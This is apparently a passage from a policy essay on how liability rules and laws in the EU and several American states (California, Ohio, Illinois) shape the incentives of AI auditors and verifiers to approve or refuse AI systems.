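However, excluding financial losses from liability weakens the seller's incentive. Suppose a seller has its own reviewers, and refusing a harmless system costs it 1 in lost profit. If it had to pay for all 9 units of harm from a harmful system, it would want them to refuse whenever *p* is above 0.10, as the public would. If a third of the harm is financial and the seller pays only for the other 6 units, its preferred threshold rises to 0.14. If, in addition, only half the injured people claim, the seller pays for 3 units and the threshold rises to 0.25.

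The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to make it easier for people to prove that a company's fault had led to a harmful output, but withdrew it in 2025. Lawmakers are now arguing about whether to revive such rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system.

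*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who objects to treating AI differently from other products: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". New fault-based rules would make it more expensive for careless companies to permit what they should have stopped. They might also make individual reviewers more defensive, because claimants would look for someone's mistake.

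A company that is liable in place of its reviewer can still pass the pressure on to her. This problem seems at least as serious as the usual objection to company liability, that a reviewer who never pays damages may become careless. American military doctors seem to have practised defensive medicine even though the government paid the claims. A company that loses more from a delayed launch than it expects to pay in damages will press its reviewer to approve.

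Companies can also decide in advance who inside them has the power to stop a system. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to do this for the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These resources make it easier for a reviewer to defend a refusal, but naming her as responsible for a risk also makes her easier to blame.

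### Appeals to someone other than her boss

Complaints about the hospital reviewer's refusals go to her boss, who may have wanted the system. The hospital could send the complaints to a panel from another hospital instead. The panel could overturn a refusal, but it would have no say over her pay or promotion.

The best objection is that the panel would mostly hear appeals against refusals, because few patients know enough to appeal an approval. Its rulings might then gradually become more permissive, as with one-sided appeals over confessions. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting emergency doctors and nurses appeal approvals.

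An independent panel could also hide an overseer's incompetence. If her boss never hears when the panel reverses her decisions, she could make bad ones for years. Perhaps the boss should see only a yearly total of reversals, which would reveal a pattern without making each refusal feel like a test.

Brundage and colleagues propose a process for resolving disputes between auditors and AI companies that leads to arbitration if necessary. The company could first correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would record the company's objections and how she dealt with them. Any remaining disagreement could go to an arbitrator without holding up the audit.

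Arbitrators might be timid too. A large AI company could be involved in many of these disputes, so if it helped choose the arbitrators, they would have a reason to keep it happy. The proposal would solve the problem only if an outside body appointed them.

### American bills that protect developers or verifiers

Several American bills involve private organisations, often called independent verification organisations, that check AI systems. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the bargain promoted by Fathom, a group that backs such bills. A company that volunteered for certification against a heightened standard of care would get some protection from liability in return.

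This bargain could put more pressure on the verifier. Suppose a certificate would save a developer $10 million in expected damages. If the verifier refuses to grant it, the developer loses that saving, and so has more reason to complain, sue or hire someone else next time. Legal protection for the developer therefore raises *c* for the verifier.

California considered the bargain and then dropped it. Under an early version of its bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

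A verifier can qualify for state designation only if its payment doesn't depend on the result and the client doesn't control its conclusions. The state will also set up procedures for withdrawing the designation, for instance over misleading reports. But the law doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, so a company that expects a bad report can choose not to order one.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, offered legal protection in exchange for verification. If the hospital's system had been verified for the relevant risk, an injured patient would need clear and convincing evidence, for example, that the defendant was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored its conditions, and that this caused the injury. A developer who was only careless could therefore escape liability.

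The Ohio bill is much harsher on verifiers. If a system they have verified causes material harm of the kind they were supposed to prevent, the attorney general must revoke their licence, however careful they were. If an organisation verified 50 systems a year, each with an independent 2% chance of causing such harm, it would have a 64% chance of facing revocation over at least one of them. The attorney general could let the organisation fix the problem instead if the public interest required it, but a sensible organisation would still avoid risky systems. Brundage and colleagues fear that liability could drive auditors away from the highest-risk systems, where independent checks are most valuable.

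The Great American AI Act goes to the other extreme. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months, and make verifiers immune from "claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". That wording seems to cover lawsuits by people the model injures, but not obviously a lawsuit by a developer that objects to a harsh report.

If so, the draft protects verifiers from the wrong people, because it lowers *B* and leaves *c* unchanged. In the hospital example, that would move the threshold from 0.10 towards 0.30. Verifiers could still lose their licences for lacking independence, using obsolete methods or breaking the rules, but the summary doesn't list approving a dangerous model as a reason. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July, House members introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act,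 which also proposes audits.

Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite lawsuit, in which a company sues an auditor whose honest report damaged its share price. They would protect auditors who follow best practice, but want to avoid a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations asked for auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Whether this would make auditors lenient depends on who could sue. If only the developer could sue, auditors would face more pressure to approve, whereas letting injured people sue would counter that pressure.

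Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. A law signed in July 2026 makes developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the attorney general can read it. But the law does not license auditors, and developers hire their own, so an auditor may still worry about losing a client.

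| Rule or proposal | What it makes more costly, and for whom | What it makes less costly, and for whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Wrongful permission, for the company selling the system | |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Wrongful permission, for companies at fault | |
| Illinois law | Breaking safety rules, for large developers | |
| California law | Misleading reports, for verifiers | |
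| Ohio bill | Wrongful permission, for verifiers | Wrongful permission, for developers of verified systems |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Breaking safety rules, for large developers | Wrongful permission, for verifiers |
| Longpre and colleagues | | Critical findings, for outside researchers |
| Brundage and colleagues | Careless audits, for auditors | Critical findings, for careful auditors |

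On their own, these rules might make verifiers too strict, because none of them directly penalises a wrongful refusal. But much of the pressure against refusing comes from the client, who chooses and pays the verifier. California's ban on payment by result removes the crudest form of that pressure, but the client can still hire a more agreeable verifier the next year.
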